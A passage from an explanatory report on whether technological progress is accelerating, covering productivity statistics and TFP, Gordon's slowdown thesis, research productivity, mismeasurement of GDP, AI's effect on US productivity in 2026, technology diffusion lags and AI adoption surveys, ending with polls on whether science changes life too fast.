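Counts are most reliable over short periods, when the rules for granting patents and authors' citation habits have had little time to change. They can also show which fields were unusually active at a given date, as Kelly's measure does for electricity and computing. Over a century, what a patent, a paper or a milestone represents changes too much for counts alone to show whether invention has sped up.

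## Productivity statistics

Productivity statistics measure the combined effect of all inventions on what an economy produces, so nobody has to decide which inventions matter. The usual measure is total factor productivity (TFP), which grew much faster in the United States before 1970 than afterwards. Economists disagree about whether technological progress slowed down or the statistics missed much of it.

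### How economists calculate TFP

Nobody can observe TFP directly. Economists take the growth of output, subtract the part they would expect from additional capital and labour, and call the remainder TFP growth:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

Capital means machines, buildings and software, and labour means hours of work. The shares are the fractions of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. *Technology and Productivity* (Block, 2022) explains that economists justify using these shares as weights by assuming that each input in a competitive market earns what it adds to production.

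Suppose a country's output rises in one year from $1,000 billion to $1,030 billion, after inflation. Its capital grows from $3,000 billion to $3,120 billion, and its hours of work from 20 billion to 20.2 billion. Workers receive 65% of income. Output has grown by 3%, capital by 4% and hours by 1%, so:

TFP growth = 3% − (0.35 × 4%) − (0.65 × 1%) = 0.95%

Labour productivity, or output per hour, grew by about 2%. A little over half of that growth came from workers having more equipment (capital deepening), and the rest came from total factor productivity (TFP). Many economists also count better education as additional labour. If better education made the average hour of work 0.4% more effective, TFP growth would drop to 0.69%.

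Measured TFP growth also depends on the weights given to labour and capital. In the third quarter of 2026, labour's share of output in American business outside farming fell to 53%, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). With that share, TFP growth in the example would be 0.59% instead of 0.95%, even though output, capital and hours are the same. If labour's share falls because companies gain power over prices or wages, the new weights no longer reflect what each input contributes, and the lower figure is misleading.

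In 1957 Robert Solow popularised the method of measuring technical change as the growth that remains after accounting for labour and capital. He found that American output per hour had doubled between 1909 and 1949, and attributed 87.5% of the increase to technical change and 12.5% to capital. But this remainder, which Moses Abramovitz had called a "measure of our ignorance" in 1956, contains everything the economist has not measured, including better management, idle factories and errors in the data.

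Block thinks it is arbitrary to measure technical progress by total factor productivity (TFP). In the 1980s Japanese carmakers needed fewer hours per car than American ones, although their machines and wages were similar. The Japanese firms had parts delivered just in time and let assembly workers stop the line to fix mistakes. Their advantage would count as technical progress under TFP, though no scientific breakthrough lay behind it. This is a good objection to treating TFP as a measure of invention, but improvements in how a factory is run are still improvements in technique.

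Weak demand is a bigger problem. When sales fall, companies keep many of their staff and machines but use them less, so TFP falls too. According to Block's paper, French TFP grew 0.05% a year from 2005 to 2014, compared with 0.54% in the United States. French companies could buy much the same computers and software as American companies, so technology is unlikely to explain the difference. TFP is more informative over several decades, because booms and recessions largely cancel out.

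### Gordon's special century

The economist Robert Gordon makes the best-known case that progress has slowed. *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (Gordon, 2016) summarises his book on the subject, in which he calls the years from 1870 to 1970 a special century of changes that could happen only once. American life expectancy at birth rose from 45 to 72 years over that period.

*Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (Gordon, 2012) describes daily life before these changes. In 1885 the average housewife in North Carolina walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water. City horses dropped five to ten tons of manure per square mile every day. Homes were dark and smoky, and families took warm bricks to bed because only the room with the stove had heat.

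Gordon attributes the transformation to a few inventions that arrived close together. Inventors produced electric light and a workable internal combustion engine within three months of each other in late 1879, and the number of city waterworks grew tenfold between 1870 and 1900. Electricity led to lifts, household appliances and air conditioning, and the engine led to cars, lorries and aeroplanes. Clean water and sewers greatly reduced infectious disease. The speed of travel, which levelled off with the Boeing 707, is his best example of a change that happens only once.

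He argues that invention became narrower after 1970 rather than stopping, with most advances in entertainment, communication and information handling, while food, clothing, housing, transport and health improved more slowly. In *Despite What You Might Think, Major Technological Changes Are Coming More Slowly*, a 2019 Scientific American column, Wade Roush applies this to flight. Charles Lindbergh dined with Orville Wright in 1927 and watched Apollo 11 take off as Neil Armstrong's guest 42 years later. Roush contrasts this with technologies that were still prototypes when he wrote, such as fusion power and self-driving cars. Self-driving taxis have since begun carrying paying passengers in several cities.

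The table gives Gordon's TFP growth rates for the United States, as Block reports them. The last column converts them into yearly gains on an index that starts at 100 in 1920.

| Period | TFP growth (% a year) | Years to double at that rate | Index points gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.89 | 37 | 3.1 |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57 | 122 | 1.6 |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03 | 68 | 3.2 |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40 | 174 | 1.3 |

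Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) slowed after 1970, whether measured in percentages or in index points. During the computer boom of 1994–2004, TFP growth in percentage terms was little more than half the average for the half-century before 1970, but in index points it matched that average. Thomas Philippon argues in *Additive Growth* (2022) that TFP tends to rise by steady amounts rather than steady percentages. If he is right, a gradual decline in the percentage rate is normal, but the drop around 1970 still needs explaining.

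Gordon's special century began in 1870, but in his figures total factor productivity (TFP) grew quickly only from 1920 to 1970. From 1890 to 1920 it grew roughly a third as fast, about as slowly as after 1970. Output per hour followed the same pattern, growing 1.50% a year in 1890–1920, 2.82% in 1920–1970 and 1.62% in 1970–2014. Factories and households needed decades to adopt electricity and engines, and the statistics may also have missed many of the early benefits. Someone judging electricity by TFP in 1910 would have been disappointed, so slow TFP growth today is weak evidence that recent inventions are unimportant.

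William Nordhaus, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books, checked the slowdown against other data. In his alternative series, TFP grew 1.7% a year from 1890 to 1970 and 1.0% a year from 1970 to 2014. The series does not show the surge Gordon finds during the Depression and the Second World War, so the slowdown is better established than the timing of the earlier peak. Nordhaus attributes the slowdown to many causes, including higher energy prices, more regulation, a shift from manufacturing to services and a shortage of fundamental inventions.

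Gordon also forecast that American output per hour would grow by only 1.20% a year from 2015 to 2040. He used the average growth rate since 1970 but left out 1994–2004, when offices replaced paper and filing cabinets with software and the internet, because he considers that decade unlikely to be repeated. Leaving out the best decade lowers the forecast, and in doing so he assumes that no other technology will have a similar effect. Sichel (2016), in *Two Books for the Price of One*, admires Gordon's history but finds the forecast speculative and sees plenty of room for optimism.

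The historian Joel Mokyr, one of the optimists, expects technology to change life in the foreseeable future as much as it did in the century and a half since the American Civil War. Gordon (2018), in *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation*, calculates that if the foreseeable future means 50 years, productivity would have to grow by about 6% a year, three times its average since 1865. This makes Mokyr's prediction look ambitious, but he might reasonably reply that productivity is the wrong measure of how much life changes.

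### The slowdown in other countries

Productivity growth also slowed in other rich countries, which should have escaped the slowdown if American policy or schools had caused it. Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2014), in *Productivity trends from 1890 to 2012 in advanced countries*, found two waves of productivity growth across 13 countries, a big one after the second industrial revolution (the era of electricity and engines) and a small one from information technology. The big wave reached the United States between the world wars and most of the other countries after 1945.

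In *Total Factor Productivity in Advanced Countries*, the same economists (Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat, 2017) later tested whether better education, newer equipment and the spread of electricity and computers could explain the two waves. They report that the waves remained after they adjusted for these factors, as did the slowdowns after 1973 and in recent years. Cette, Fernald and Mojon (2020), in *Long-run TFP Growth*, extended the same data for the United States, the euro area, Britain and Japan, but could not explain most of the current slowdown either.

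Gordon's 2018 paper compares growth in output per hour since 1950. Developed East Asia here means Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore.

| Growth in output per hour (% a year) | United States | Western Europe | Developed East Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1970 | 2.61 | 4.76 | 6.71 |
| 1970–1996 | 1.50 | 2.73 | 3.47 |
| 1996–2006 | 2.38 | 1.50 | 2.47 |
| 2006–2016 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 1.45 |

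After 1945, European and Asian countries were rebuilding and could adopt in a few years techniques that Americans had been using since the 1920s. Their growth had to slow once they had caught up, so much of their slowdown has little to do with the pace of invention. The American figures are therefore the best guide to how fast the most advanced techniques were improving. But catching up cannot explain why growth fell everywhere after 2006, including in the United States.

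### Research effort and research productivity

A technology can go on improving at the same rate while each improvement becomes more expensive. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measure this expense by splitting growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts researchers by dividing research spending by the average earnings of highly educated workers, so that rising salaries do not look like rising effort. It mostly measures results as percentage improvements, such as yearly growth in crop yields or in the number of transistors on a chip. Research productivity is the results divided by the number of researchers.

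In the simplest case, computer chips, the number of transistors on a chip has grown by about 35% a year since the early 1970s, but keeping up that rate now takes more than 18 times as many researchers. Research productivity has therefore fallen to about an eighteenth of its earlier level. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier version of the paper, reported a decline of 6.8% a year, which halves productivity every ten years.

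The table gives more of their results. Where there are two figures, they come from two ways of counting the relevant research.

| Measure of progress | Period | Change in research productivity (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8 |
| Maize yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2 to −9.9 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −4.4 to −7.3 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −3.3 to −6.1 |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2015 | −3.5 |
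| Years of life saved from heart disease | 1968–2011 | −3.7 to −7.2 |
| TFP of the whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.1 |

Research effort across the whole economy has increased 23-fold since the 1930s while growth in total factor productivity has fallen, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. This alone doesn't show that ideas are harder to find, because an economy with more kinds of products needs more researchers to improve them all at the same rate, even if each product is as easy to improve as before. Bloom and his co-authors studied single products to rule out this explanation.

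The results also depend on measuring progress in percentages. Intel's first processor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and one of its desktop processors in 2014 had about 2.6 billion. A 35% improvement meant about 800 more transistors in 1971 and about 900 million more in 2014. Even with 18 times as many researchers, the increase per researcher was roughly 60,000 times as large. Percentages are better for explaining economic growth, which is itself a percentage, but they do not show that chip researchers achieve less than their predecessors in any ordinary sense.

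Moore's law continued at a steady pace because companies hired more researchers, whereas TFP growth in the whole economy fell even though research effort rose. The blog Nintil notes that Bloom and his co-authors study how much research steady progress requires, which is a separate question from whether progress has stagnated. It adds that a follow-up study using the same method found a similar decline in research productivity outside the United States.

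The increasing research effort needed for each improvement matters most for forecasts. If the number of chip researchers stopped growing and their productivity continued to fall by 6.8% a year, the rate of improvement would halve every decade. Research effort cannot grow faster than the population and the economy forever, unless something other than people can do the research.

### What GDP leaves out

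The main objection to the claim that productivity growth has slowed is that statisticians have failed to measure recent progress. Estimates of total factor productivity (TFP) are only as accurate as the figures for real output, which is the value of what a country produces after adjusting for inflation. If a product improves and statisticians record only its price, they overstate inflation and understate output.

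Nordhaus uses lighting as an example. Statisticians track the prices of bulbs and electricity, but people buy both for the light. Producing 800 lumens for 50,000 hours takes 50 old-fashioned bulbs costing $50 and electricity costing $300. One LED bulb costing $5 gives the same light with $30 of electricity. The price of light has fallen by 90%, but price indexes miss the fall because they treat a dollar spent on the new bulb as buying the same amount of light as a dollar spent on the old one. In an earlier study, Nordhaus found that conventional methods had overstated the rise in the price of light since about 1800 roughly a thousandfold.

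The example shows that official figures understate progress, but the critics can explain the slowdown this way only if the understatement has grown. If statisticians missed one percentage point of growth a year both before and after 1970, the true slowdown would be the same size as the measured one.

Gordon argues that official statistics miss less of the improvement in living standards than they used to. Official output figures left out most of the benefits of running water, indoor bathrooms and lower infant mortality, and the American consumer price index did not include cars until 1936. He cites calculations by Nicholas Crafts in which counting the value of longer lives triples the growth of output per person in both 1900–1929 and 1929–1950. Nordhaus agrees that the missing gains from better health were larger in Gordon's "special century" (1870–1970) than before or after. Correcting for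 them would make the slowdown after 1970 look worse.

The mismeasurement argument is stronger for the years since 2004, when many of the most popular new products have been free. Its best-known advocates, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, wrote the chapter "Computing Bounty: GDP and Beyond" for a book on the growth slowdown edited by Lindsey. Search engines, online maps and video calls add little to gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of output, because users pay nothing for them. A smartphone can even reduce GDP by replacing a camera, a music player and a satnav that people used to buy separately.

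In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), Chad Syverson tested in four ways whether unmeasured digital goods could plausibly account for the slowdown after 2004. He estimated that by 2015, US output was about $3 trillion a year lower than it would have been without the slowdown.

- Productivity also slowed in dozens of other countries, and it did not slow more in those that used or produced more information technology.
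- The existing estimates of what the internet was worth to its users came to far less than $3 trillion.
- If digital industries had produced even a modest part of the missing output, their true growth would have been several times the official figure.
- Companies that pay staff to make free products should push national income above national output. Income did exceed output, but the gap appeared before the slowdown and came from unusually high profits, not wages.

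In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016), David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf corrected the official prices of computers and other equipment for improvements in quality. The corrections raised estimated productivity growth more in 1995–2004 than afterwards, because the United States made more of its own hardware in the earlier period. This made the slowdown in output per hour slightly larger. The three economists accepted that free services benefit people, but argued that most of the benefit comes in leisure time and does not mean that businesses are producing more with the same inputs.

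Syverson's second test has since weakened. In 2019 Brynjolfsson and two colleagues published surveys asking Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up various services for a year. The median answer for search engines was $17,530. For about 250 million adults, that comes to more than $4 trillion, which exceeds all the missing output. But people already had search engines in 2004, so only the increase in their value since then could help explain the slowdown. People would also put a high value on older inventions in such a survey. In a 2012 paper, Gordon asks readers to choose between giving up everything invented since 2002 and giving up running water and indoor toilets, and he expects nearly everyone to keep the water and toilets.

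The slowdown in business productivity after 2004 is therefore probably real. The critics have a stronger case about daily life, which can change a great deal through products that hardly affect GDP.

### AI and American productivity in late 2026

American productivity growth has picked up. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's report of official data from 5 November. That left output per hour 2.1% higher than a year earlier. It has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019.

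So far productivity has grown faster than Gordon forecast. His 1.20% is for the whole economy, where productivity grows more slowly than in business. In the decade or so before the pandemic, the gap was about half a percentage point. Subtracting that from the 2.2% for business leaves about 1.7%, still well above his forecast, though this period covers only seven of the forecast's 25 years.

Productivity figures for a single quarter mean little. US productivity grew 3.6% in the third quarter, when economists had expected 2.8%, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *إنتاجية العاملين في الولايات المتحدة تقفز 3.6 % خلال الربع الثالث*, and the government raised its second-quarter figure from 1.4% to 2.1% on the same day. Longer averages are also revised. In early 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) concluded that Americans had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it had thought. Largely because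 of this revision, its estimate of average growth since 2019 rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, an increase that makes up more than a quarter of the improvement on 2007–2019.

Some economists give AI part of the credit for the pickup in productivity. Goldman Sachs analysts found it concentrated in technology, scientific research, engineering and consulting, where AI is most useful, but called it "probably premature" to attribute all of it to AI, according to Mint's *Behind job weakness are hints of a productivity revival*. The same article mentions a small 2025 MIT study in which 95% of 52 organisations had earned nothing from their AI projects.

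The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised*, a Reuters report from January 2026, says that spending on AI probably drove productivity growth of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025. This spending can raise productivity statistics without AI making workers more productive, because building and equipping data centres raises output while employing few people, even if nobody finds a use for the data centres. Companies were also hiring very little, which economists blamed partly on trade and immigration policy.

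The timing only modestly supports the idea that AI caused the faster productivity growth. The faster growth is an average since 2019, and ChatGPT was not released until November 2022. In the year to September 2026, AI models improved a great deal, but productivity grew by 2.1%, slightly less than the average since 2019. If AI were already the main cause, growth in the latest year should have been among the highest.

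TFP would be a better test than output per hour because it subtracts the effect of additional equipment. If the capital stock in the earlier example had grown by 6% instead of 4%, with the same growth in output and hours, output per hour would still have risen by 2%, but TFP would have grown by 0.25% instead of 0.95%. Heavy investment in data centres could therefore raise output per hour without much TFP growth. The official TFP figures are annual, so the quarterly releases are not enough to answer the question.

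Studies of individual tasks find much larger effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a review in which AI usually raised productivity by 20–60% in controlled studies and by 15–30% in most workplace experiments. These gains may be smaller in final output. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads.

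Bottlenecks could explain much of the gap between the 180% and 30% increases. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release, and design, testing and approval take the rest. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of the original, which allows 30% more releases. Even instant coding would allow only 56% more. The result for downloads is more worrying, because additional software that nobody wants adds nothing to output.

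Economists estimate AI's effect on the whole economy by multiplying the share of tasks it affects by the saving on each task. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) puts the gain in total factor productivity at no more than about 0.7% over ten years. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses a similar method and estimates a gain of 20%, multiplying the share of tasks affected (19.9%) by the productivity gain on those tasks (175.1%) and by labour's share of costs (57%).

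Two assumptions account for nearly all the difference. Acemoglu expects only about a quarter of the affected tasks to be profitable to automate within ten years, while the higher estimate includes all of them. He also assumes a saving of 27% per task. That figure is based on early studies of call centres and writing, and it now looks low.

But 175% is too high, because the method calls for cost savings, and no cost can fall by more than 100%. A worker who becomes 175% more productive needs 64% less time for the same task. Using 64% lowers the estimate from 20% to about 7%, or 0.7% a year. Growth of that size would be large enough to show up in national statistics within a few years. Acemoglu's estimate amounts to less than 0.1% a year, smaller than the 0.2-point revision to average growth in early 2026.

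## How quickly new technologies spread

A new technology adds nothing to a country's output until people there use it. Economists measure its spread in three ways. The first, the adoption lag, is the number of years between the technology's invention and its first use in a given country. The second is the number of years from first use until some share of people, households or firms have it. The third, intensity of use, is how much they use it. A country might get its first tractor ten years after the invention, take another fifty years to get one onto half its farms, and still plough far less land per tractor than its neighbours.

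### Two centuries of adoption lags

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries, using data from 1820 to 2003. The technologies include steamships, railways, telephones, electricity, MRI scanners and the internet. The average lag was 47 years and the median 35. The published version, Comin and Hobijn (2010), gives an average of 45 years.

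Few countries recorded when someone first used a telephone or a steamship, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from later data. On a logarithmic scale, use of a technology rises steeply at first and then flattens, so a country whose curve is still steep in a given year probably started late. They estimated that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent, while Argentina adopted them in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. The method fails where the data are noisy or start too late, so they kept only 836 of their 1,278 country-technology pairs.

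Newer technologies reached countries much sooner after they were invented, with the average lag falling by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. The trend was about as steep before 1950 as after, so it began long before computers.

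This is better evidence of acceleration than a milestone chart because it applies one definition to every technology. But the trend can't continue in a straight line. A later study puts the internet's average lag at six years, counted from 1983. If the lag had kept shrinking from there by 4.3 years per decade, it would have reached zero for technologies invented around 1997.

The choice of technologies may also exaggerate the trend, because researchers pick ones that are already important. The steamship could take a century to spread and still be included, but an invention from 1970 spreading as slowly would not look important yet. This can't explain the whole trend, because lags had already fallen a long way among nineteenth-century technologies, all of which have had plenty of time to spread. In the later study, the average lags are 110 years for steamships, 49 for telephones and 36 for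 cars.

### Arriving sooner, used less

The later study, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017), covers 25 technologies in 139 countries and finds an average lag of 42 years. After adjusting for income, it also separates the lag from how much people use a technology. A country lags if its curve has the same shape as another's but runs some years behind, whereas a curve that stays lower even in the long run means people there use the technology less.

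Lags in rich and poor countries converged. The fitted trends give a lag of about 37 years in Western countries and 79 elsewhere for a technology invented in 1820, and about 11 and 14 years for one invented in 1980.

Intensity of use diverged between Western and non-Western countries. On average, non-Western countries used the technologies 47% as intensively as Western ones, and the gap was generally wider for newer technologies. In Comin and Mestieri's model, these differences in diffusion account for about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between the two groups since 1820.

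The divergence varied by technology. In the average country in the sample, intensity was 83% of the Western level for spinning machines, 27% for cars, 47% for the internet and 55% for PCs. The gap is widest for cars, tractors and harvesters, which need roads, fuel and large farms, and narrower for the computing technologies that came later. This fits *Average number of years to adopt selected technologies by year of invention*, which reports that the gap widened until well into the twentieth century and is now narrowing. *How do new technologies diffuse*, which adds newer digital and energy technologies for a total of 31, puts intensity in developing economies at 53% of the level in advanced ones.

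### Telephones, apps and start dates

A popular chart shows that old technologies took decades to spread and new ones take months. CCIA's *2025 Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy* (2025), from an association of technology companies, has a typical version, which compares the spread of electrification, the car, the internet, the smartphone and generative AI by years since introduction. Other versions list how long each product took to reach 100 million users, such as about 75 years for the telephone and two months for ChatGPT.

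Comparing how long technologies took to reach 100 million users makes old ones seem slower to spread than they were. The United States had fewer than 50 million people when Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, and it did not have 100 million until about 1915. A whole household also shared one telephone, while each app user has an account.

Using percentages solves that problem but leaves the choice of start date. About 40% of Americans used the internet by 2000, and how long that took depends on when the internet began:

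| Starting point | Year | Years to about 40% |
|---|---|---|
| ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, links its first computers | 1969 | 31 |
| ARPANET switches to today's internet protocols | 1983 | 17 |
| The World Wide Web opens to the public | 1991 | 9 |
| The US government retires its network and commercial traffic takes over | 1995 | 5 |

Comin and Mestieri count from 1983. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) counts from 1995 because it dates each technology from its first mass-market version. It dates AI from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so AI took less than two years to reach nearly 40%. The figure would be seven years counting from 2017, when researchers at Google published the design behind today's language models, and 66 years counting from the perceptron, a neural network of 1958.

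AI still spread faster than the internet when both are counted from similar events, either the mass-market launch (two years for AI, five for the internet) or the underlying design (seven years for AI, 17 for the internet). The popular chart is misleading because it counts the telephone from its patent but an app from the day the finished product went on sale.

Infrastructure makes an even bigger difference. A family that wanted electric light in 1900 needed a power station nearby, a line along the street, wiring in the walls and money for all of it. In 1935 only about one American farm in ten had mains electricity, largely because power companies didn't think running lines to the rest would be profitable. Someone who wanted to try ChatGPT in 2022 could do so for free on a phone or computer they already owned. The chart's figure for electricity includes the decades people spent building the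 grid, but its figure for ChatGPT starts after other companies had built the mobile networks and sold billions of smartphones. The Decoder makes a similar point about PCs and the internet, which cost more and needed more infrastructure than AI tools do.

A fairer comparison is between ChatGPT and earlier products that could also rely on existing networks. Television sets used the existing electric grid, and the share of American households with one rose from 9% in 1950 to 87% in 1960. Radio reached 40% of households about ten years after the first commercial stations opened in 1920. The PC took about 12 years to reach 40% of adults, by the St. Louis Fed's count. Household figures make radio's adoption look faster, since one set counts for everyone at home, but they still show that fast adoption is not new.

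The apps on these charts are also the rare successes, and people who sign up for an app may not keep using it. Meta's Threads signed up 100 million people in five days in July 2023, but by outside estimates its daily use fell by more than half within a month.

So the direction in the chart is roughly right, since adoption lags have shortened across countries for two centuries. But the contrast between decades and months comes mostly from comparing building a network with launching a service on an existing one.

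### Old technologies in use

The historian David Edgerton objects more broadly in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that most histories of technology are histories of invention. They date each technology by its first appearance and overlook what people were using at the time. They place steam power in the eighteenth century, for example, though it was far more important in 1900 than in 1800. In 1941, 38 years after the Wright Flyer, Germany invaded the Soviet Union with around 600,000 horses. At the end of the twentieth century the world made more than twice as many bicycles as cars.

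An adoption chart has the same limitation, because it shows the rise of the new technology but not what people continued to use alongside it. Edgerton would also judge a technology by how much better it is than the alternatives, which a count of users can't measure.

His approach works best for describing a period as people lived it. It is less helpful for forecasting. Almost nobody used aeroplanes in 1910, so a survey of use would have given little hint of what they would become.

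### AI among individuals

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) uses a survey designed to compare AI with earlier technologies. Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that they copied the wording and order of the questions a large government survey asked about PCs starting in 1984 and about the internet starting in 2001.

In May 2026, 61.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, up from 44.6% in August 2024, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. They first published the 2024 figure as 39.4%, so comparing that number with the latest one overstates the growth. In the current series, the share has risen by about ten percentage points a year. The gain in the latest quarter, 3.9 points, was the largest so far, so adoption shows no sign yet of slowing as it would near the top of an S-curve.

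Three years after the IBM PC came out in 1981, about 20% of adults used a PC, and after twenty years 66% did. AI has almost reached that 66% share in three and a half years.

AI's lead over the PC comes largely from use outside work. Bick and colleagues found that, as of late 2024, people had taken up AI at work about as fast as they had the PC, and only overall use had grown clearly faster. By May 2026, 45% of workers used AI for their jobs, while 54.8% of adults used it outside work, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*.

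Use is also widespread outside the United States. OpenAI said in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one in seven people in the world. This is the company's own count, and it doesn't distinguish people who ask one question a week from those who work with ChatGPT all day.

People use generative AI much less than these shares suggest. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that 41% of American workers used it for their jobs in November 2025, but only 12% used it daily. The St. Louis Fed estimated that AI assisted 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours in August 2024.

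The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) breaks down AI use by task. The researchers asked nearly 14,000 workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupations they did, and which ones AI helped with. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But among the people who did a given task, the share using AI for it exceeded half in fewer than 3% of tasks. The reported share ranged from zero for driving a truck to 61% for reading documents to gather technical information.

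### AI in firms

Firms report much lower AI use than individuals do. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that had used it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, according to Marginal Revolution's *AI and Employment* (2026).

In November 2025 the bureau started asking about AI "in any of its business functions" instead, and the share immediately jumped to 17 or 18%. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a share of 19.8% for early May 2026, and Tran's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) gives 22% for July. Together, the two series show nearly sixfold growth in under three years, but about seven percentage points of that increase came from the new wording.

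That wording matters because many firms use AI without using it in production. Among European firms that use AI, only about 21% use it in production, while 35% use it in marketing and sales, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The paper concludes that the gap between workers and firms was "mostly illusory". That goes too far, because the paper used the European pattern to predict that 34% of American firms would say yes to a broad question, twice the share that did.

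Firm size is another part of the explanation. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers, according to Allen, and 37% of these firms use AI. In the Census figure, a corner shop and a national bank each count as one firm. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the share using AI from 18% to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

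Other surveys give much higher figures. In a November 2025 survey of senior executives, firms that had adopted AI employed 78% of the labour force. Allen thinks most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the firms and people surveyed. But weighting raises the Census Bureau's own figure to only 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 percentage points between the two surveys. Most of the remaining gap probably depends on who answers and what they count as using AI.

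The workers' answers support this. If firms that report using AI employ 32% of workers, but 41% of workers said they used it for their jobs, then many of those workers must work for firms that answered no. Perhaps the person who filled in the form didn't know that colleagues used AI, or didn't think that drafting emails with a chatbot counted as the business using it.

Much of the gap between individuals and firms disappears once we compare similar things, but firms do seem slower. A person can try a chatbot in a minute, while a company has to decide which data staff may enter, who checks the results and how jobs should change. In an August 2026 survey by the New York Fed, firms that had not adopted AI mostly worried about data privacy, accuracy and a lack of skilled staff. They cited cost least often, which sets AI apart from electrification. *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*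 (Garcia Luna, 2026) reports that most businesses that don't use AI say it doesn't apply to what they do.

Even firms that have adopted AI often use it narrowly. The New York Fed's *Regional businesses are adopting AI without widespread layoffs* reports that more than 60% of service firms in its region now use AI, up from 40% a year earlier, but that a small share of their workers usually accounts for most of the use. In the Census data, 57% of adopting firms use it in three or fewer business functions.

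The spread of AI across countries follows the pattern that Comin and Mestieri found. AI tools reached most of the world almost at once, so the adoption lag is close to zero, but use varies widely. According to the St. Louis Fed, more than 35% of firms in Denmark, Finland and Sweden use AI, compared with less than 10% in Greece, Bulgaria and Romania.

People may keep using a technology more even after the number of users levels off. The St. Louis Fed found that workers who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newer users did, and its researchers think people learn from experience where it helps. But the keenest users may also have started first, and it's hard to separate the two explanations with a single survey.

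## Surveys and experiments on perceived change

By mid-2026 most Americans of working age used generative AI, and most American adults said it was developing too fast. Answers like this are easy to misread because pollsters ask about pace in several ways. Some ask whether change is too fast, which is a value judgement that depends on the pace a person would prefer. Others ask whether it is faster than people expected, which measures surprise. Others ask whether it is speeding up, which is a factual question that people can get wrong.

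One person can combine these answers in almost any way. Suppose AI models improve by the same percentage every year. An illustrator who foresaw this and is losing work might call the pace too fast, steady and just as expected. A patient waiting for a new drug might have expected slower progress and still find the pace too slow. A poll in which most people say "too fast" therefore doesn't show that technology is accelerating, or even that most people think it is.

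### The longest American series

Since 1979 pollsters have asked Americans whether they agree that science makes our way of life change too fast. The National Science Board's *Public assessment of whether science makes life change too fast* (2018) gives the answers up to 2016. *Science and Technology*, from NCSES, the US government's statistics centre for science, continues the series to 2022. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked the question again in September 2025 and reported the result in *Americans' Evolving Views on Science* (2025).

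| Year | Agree (%) | Sample | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 53 | 1,635 | National Science Foundation |
| 1985 | 44 | 1,986 | National Science Foundation |
| 1990 | 37 | 2,005 | National Science Foundation |
| 1997 | 36 | 2,000 | National Science Foundation |
| 2001 | 39 | 1,574 | National Science Foundation |
| 2004 | 33 | 2,025 | University of Michigan |
| 2006 | 44 | 1,864 | General Social Survey |
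| 2010 | 51 | 1,434 | General Social Survey |
| 2012 | 42 | 2,256 | General Social Survey |
| 2014 | 52 | 2,130 | General Social Survey |
| 2016 | 51 | 1,390 | General Social Survey |
| 2018 | 49 | 1,175 | General Social Survey |
| 2022 | 47 | 1,235 | General Social Survey |
| 2025 | 29 | 1,122 | NORC's AmeriSpeak panel |

The figures combine "agree" and "strongly agree". For 2018, adding the two rounded shares gives 48% instead of 49%.

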